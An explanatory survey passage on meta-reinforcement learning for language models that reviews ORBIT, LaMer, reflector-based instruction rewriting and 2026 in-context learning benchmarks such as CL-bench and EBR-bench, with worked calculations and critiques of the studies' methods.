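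Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to rewards instead of correct answers, and *meta-reinforcement learning* does this over many tasks so that the model learns how to improve on a new one. Duan, Schulman and colleagues proposed RL² in 2016, about the same time as Matching Networks, in a paper subtitled "Fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". The slow part adjusts a recurrent network's weights over many tasks, and the fast part takes place in the network's memory. The LSTMs of 2001 learned functions in the same way, but from correct answers. Language models can instead keep a record of attempts and rewards in their prompt.

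### Three attempts at an unfamiliar game

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, from February 2026, introduces a training method called ORBIT. One round works like this:

1. Pick a game and fix its hidden details, such as the map of a maze or a secret code.
2. Let the model play until it wins or runs out of moves.
3. Reset the game with the same hidden details, keep the full record in the prompt, and let the model play again. Do this twice, for three attempts in all.
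4. Give the series a reward equal to the number of attempts the model won, from 0 to 3.
5. Collect four such series for the same game. Make the moves more probable in those that beat the group's average, and less probable in those that fell below it.

If the four series score 0, 1, 1 and 2, the average is 1 and the adjustments are −1, 0, 0 and +1. Every move in a series gets the same adjustment, so a move that loses the first attempt but reveals the maze's layout gets credit if the later attempts succeed.

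Maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising what the researchers call *in-context regret*:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = T\,J^{\star} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{e=1}^{T} G^{(e)}\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of attempts, $G^{(e)}$ is the reward on attempt $e$, and $J^{\star}$ is the best average reward per attempt that any player could get on this game. If a player who knew the hidden details would always win, and the model wins its first, second and third attempts 20%, 50% and 60% of the time, its regret is 3 − 1.3 = 1.7.

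The training games were rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed habits, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and a simplified blackjack, with 512 versions of each. The test games were Maze, in which the model sees only the four neighbouring squares, and Mastermind, in which it has to work out a secret code. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The comparison model trained on the same games with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards single attempts. These are the success rates on the third attempt:

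| Unseen game | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

With 256 versions of each test game, the margin of error on a difference between two methods is roughly ±9 points. The lead on Maze barely exceeds this margin, while the lead on Mastermind is far larger.

ORBIT must use its earlier attempts on Mastermind, because it won 59% of third attempts, and a player who ignored the earlier attempts could win at most 47.5% on average. The code consists of three different digits from 1 to 6, so there are 120 codes, and each attempt allows three guesses. After a guess, the player learns how many digits are right and in place, and how many are right but misplaced. There are nine possible replies, and the first guess sorts the 120 codes into groups of 36, 27, 18, 18, 9, 6, 3, 2 and 1. In any group, the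 two remaining guesses can find at most nine codes, one with the second guess and one with the third guess after each of the eight other replies. That makes at most 57 of the 120 codes, or 47.5%. A perfect player with six earlier guesses would almost always win, so ORBIT could still improve a lot.

Mastermind also resembles Wordle, a training game in which the player deduces a hidden word from feedback on which letters are right and which are misplaced. By the earlier distinction between degrees of novelty, Mastermind is therefore a new game of a familiar kind. No training game resembles Maze that closely, and ORBIT's lead on Maze was much smaller.

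The claim to match GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, applies to the 14-billion-parameter version and its average success rate over the two test games. The researchers plot the comparison as curves without giving the numbers. In their experiments on model size, they also report whichever checkpoint did best on the third attempt at these same two games. If the GPT-5.2 comparison uses that checkpoint, it is biased in ORBIT's favor. GPT-5.2 had no special training for such games, so the result shows that targeted training can improve a small model, but not that the two models are equally capable in general.

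Success on the third attempt rose most as the model grew from 4 to 14 billion parameters, while success on the first barely changed and sometimes fell, as one would expect if larger models use the first attempt to gather information. Direct evidence of exploration is weaker. After losing the first attempt, ORBIT visited 4.7 new states on average in the second, compared with 4.1 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 1.6 for the untrained model. Most of the increase therefore came from ordinary reinforcement learning, which does not reward later attempts.

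### Discounted rewards and written reflections

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a similar method called LaMer. It differs from ORBIT in two ways. The series stops at the first success, and later successes count for less. The credit for the move at step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

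where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from that step to the end of the attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole reward of a later attempt $m$, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.6, a success on the third attempt gives 0.6 of its reward to moves in the second and 0.36 to moves in the first.

The discount determines how worthwhile exploration is. In an invented example, a steady strategy wins each attempt 40% of the time, while an exploring strategy wins the first attempt only 10% of the time but each later one 80%. The table shows the expected reward for each strategy.

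| What training rewards | Steady strategy | Exploring strategy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| First success in three attempts, γ = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| First success in three attempts, γ = 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Number of successes in three attempts (ORBIT) | 1.20 | 1.70 |

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, γ = 0.6 worked best on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and on Webshop, a simulated online shop. A value of 0.9 worked better on Minesweeper, where early clicks reveal where the mines are.

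LaMer also has the model write a reflection after each failed attempt, saying what went wrong and what to try next. The reward from the next attempt also trains the reflection step. The table compares LaMer with the best ordinary reinforcement-learning method when both use the same number of attempts per training update.

| Task | Ordinary, 1 attempt | Ordinary, up to 3 | LaMer, 1 attempt | LaMer, up to 3 |
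|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

The ordinary agent gained at most three points from two more tries. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary training makes an agent's attempts more alike, so a second try often repeats the first. On the first attempt, LaMer scored eight points lower than the ordinary agent on Minesweeper and about six points lower on Webshop, but it gained much more on later attempts. A user who can try only once would be better off with the ordinary agent on those two tasks.

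LaMer also did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the model trained on four types of chore and was tested on two others. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of the chores that involve cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and on 50.2% of those that involve moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. The chores share rooms, objects and commands, so this is a narrower test of transfer than moving from Wordle to a maze.

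*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* names a concurrent framework by "Yan et al." as its closest relative. It says the framework uses a discounted version of ORBIT's objective and was tested only on environments from training. The reference list gives the source as *PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026), but PACEvolve is a system for managing memory while a language model searches for better formulas or code. The description fits LaMer much better, even though LaMer's ALFWorld test included new types of task, so the citation is probably a mistake.

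PACEvolve is still relevant because it addresses a problem that any long record of attempts can cause. Yan and colleagues found that as the record filled with failures, the model kept proposing similar ideas, and that searches that started badly tended to stay stuck. Their system summarises old experiments, drops weak ideas from the prompt, lists failures separately to avoid repeating them, and returns to an earlier state when progress stalls.

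Jiang and colleagues also got better results with a shorter record. With only the reflections in the prompt, LaMer scored 56.4% on Sokoban and 80.5% on Minesweeper, compared with 34.8% and 69.5% with only the full attempts. The lower Sokoban score was also below that of ordinary reinforcement learning. *MAGE* (2026) likewise carries written reflections, instead of the full record, from one attempt to the next.

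### Lessons for the next task

People can't always retry the same task. For example, a chess opponent won't repeat a game move for move. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) therefore trains a model to draw lessons that help on different tasks of the same type.

Shalev and colleagues use two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The *actor* tries three or five tasks, once each, following written instructions. The *reflector* reads the record of those attempts and rewrites the instructions, which the actor then uses on a new batch of tasks. Only the reflector's weights change in training. To score a new set of instructions, they have the actor retry the batch that the reflector has just read about.

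In m-way k-shot terms, this scores the model on its support set. A reflector could earn a high reward with advice that fits only those tasks, such as where to find one particular potato. Shalev and colleagues ask the reflector to write for future tasks, but the reward doesn't enforce this. Scoring the instructions on a fresh batch of tasks would enforce it.

The tests properly separate training from testing by type of task. The table gives success rates on two unseen types of ALFWorld chore and four unseen types of task from MiniHack, a collection of small grid-world games. Each result averages ten runs of ten rewrites.

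| Unseen task type | Original instructions | Untrained reflector, 3 tasks | Trained, 3 tasks | Untrained reflector, 5 tasks | Trained, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool and place | 13.3% | 42.4% | 49.2% | 38.8% | 48.0% |
| Pick two | 27.7% | 34.6% | 42.5% | 28.3% | 41.2% |
| Dark room | 35.0% | 48.4% | 51.9% | 42.8% | 48.1% |
| Read | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% |
| Put on | 24.8% | 26.6% | 30.0% | 22.8% | 34.1% |
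| Zap | 10.4% | 18.8% | 14.1% | 23.1% | 27.8% |

The trained reflector beat the untrained one in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The gains over the original instructions are less reliable. Shalev and colleagues picked the best of the ten rewrites using the same tasks that provide the final score, so luck alone would make the chosen rewrite look better than the single original. Both reflectors had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fairer.

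They also report that performance kept improving after the fourth rewrite, although the training data contained only four per run. The evidence for this is mixed. Their curve tracks the best score so far, which can't fall, and between 32.5% and 55% of the winning instructions came from the last six rewrites, compared with the roughly 60% expected if all ten were equally good. However, ties went to the earlier rewrite, which lowers the later rewrites' share somewhat, and in one ALFWorld condition a quarter of the winners came from the tenth rewrite.

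A reflector trained on MiniHack with batches of five beat the untrained one on four of ALFWorld's six types of household task, but one trained with batches of three did worse on all six. Shalev and colleagues suggest that small batches gave too little signal, because the reflector learns nothing from a batch in which every candidate fails every task.

### How well strong models learned from context in 2026

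The experiments above used small models. CL-bench (Dou, Zhang et al., February 2026) tests how well the strongest models learn new material from a prompt. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that was very unlikely to be in the models' training data, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual of a new product. The 1,899 tasks require the model to apply that knowledge, for instance by deciding a case under those laws. Without the context, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

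The ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The hardest tasks required finding a pattern in data or working inside a simulation, and the models solved about 12% of these. More than half of the failed answers ignored relevant parts of the context, and at least 60% misused what they did take from it.

*CL-bench Life* (2026) followed in April with 405 tasks based on everyday material, such as group chats, scattered notes and exercise logs. GPT-5.4 solved the most, 19.3%, and the average over ten models was 13.8%. Without the context, GPT-5.4 solved 1.7%.

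These strict scores measure how often a model gets everything right, so solving a fifth of the tasks doesn't mean that a model learned only a fifth of the material. A CL-bench answer has to meet all of its task's conditions, and there are about 17 per task on average. A model that met each of 17 conditions independently with a probability of 92% would solve only about 24% of the tasks. On CL-bench Life, GPT-5.4 met at least 60% of the conditions on about 77% of tasks.

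The scores are also dated, since the leading companies have released stronger models. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has more recent results, as of December 2026, and directly tests learning from repeated attempts. A model plays an obscure board game ten times, taking notes during and between games, and its score is the better of the last two. It can reach up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI measures learning by subtracting the score the same model gets when it plays only two games.

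In July 2026, this difference was close to zero or negative for every model tested. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from the extra games in one setting, and other leading models were gaining two or three. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, average scores have also passed the median of Epoch AI's human players. Part of Astra's jump came from a card that let it skip much of the game's strategy, and Epoch AI has since banned that card. The gain from practice is better evidence of learning than the raw score, because a strong model may play well from the start. The results don't show whether the improvement came from training across attempts or from better models in general.

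Claude Sonnet 4.6 topped an earlier leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which scores systems on sequences of related tasks. It scored 0.196 in an entry listed simply as in-context learning and 0.185 inside Claude Code, a full agent program, so the agent program brought no visible benefit there.

### What carries over from m-way k-shot training

The two kinds of training line up closely.

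| m-way k-shot episode | Series of attempts |
|---|---|
| Support set | Earlier attempts and their outcomes |
| Query | The next attempt |
| Correct label for each example | Often only success or failure at the end |
| New random labels in every episode | A new hidden map, code or word in every task |
| Held-out classes or data sets | Held-out games or types of task |

Hidden details must change from task to task for the same reason labels must. If every maze had the same map, the model could store the route in its weights and ignore its earlier attempts. MetaICL kept its original label words, which allowed a similar shortcut. Shalev and colleagues held out whole types of task because a reflector could otherwise memorise one good set of instructions per type.

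Variety in the training games probably matters here too, but the evidence is thin. ORBIT trained on only five games, and no experiment varied that number. It allowed three attempts in both training and testing because the model's prompt could hold only 32,768 tokens, so its results don't show whether the skill extends to ten attempts. Anyone who saves checkpoints in case in-context learning fades should choose between them using games left out of the final test.

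Learning from trial and error adds the need to explore, because the model's own actions produce the support examples, which the trainer picks in an ordinary episode. An agent that makes the same opening moves each time fills its prompt with copies of one example. Training must also reward moves that lead to failure but reveal something useful, which is never necessary with an ordinary query loss.

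The flipped-label test also needs a new form. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) puts a model's earlier attempts and their scores in its prompt, and its title describes the result as "closer to ICL than RL", meaning closer to copying examples than to learning from rewards. Swapping the scores of good and bad attempts could distinguish the two, because a model that learns from rewards should then change its behaviour, while one that copies whatever is in its prompt would not.

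Length is a much bigger constraint here than in image episodes, because a single attempt at a game can take thousands of tokens, while 25 support examples in an image episode take 25. ORBIT gave a reward of zero to any series of attempts that became too long for the prompt, which also teaches the model to be brief. In Epoch AI's board game, a model fills its prompt several times per game and has to rely on summaries and notes. Summarising earlier, at 250,000 tokens, raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points but lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. The best point to summarise therefore differs between models, and a test that uses one setting for all of them can underrate some.
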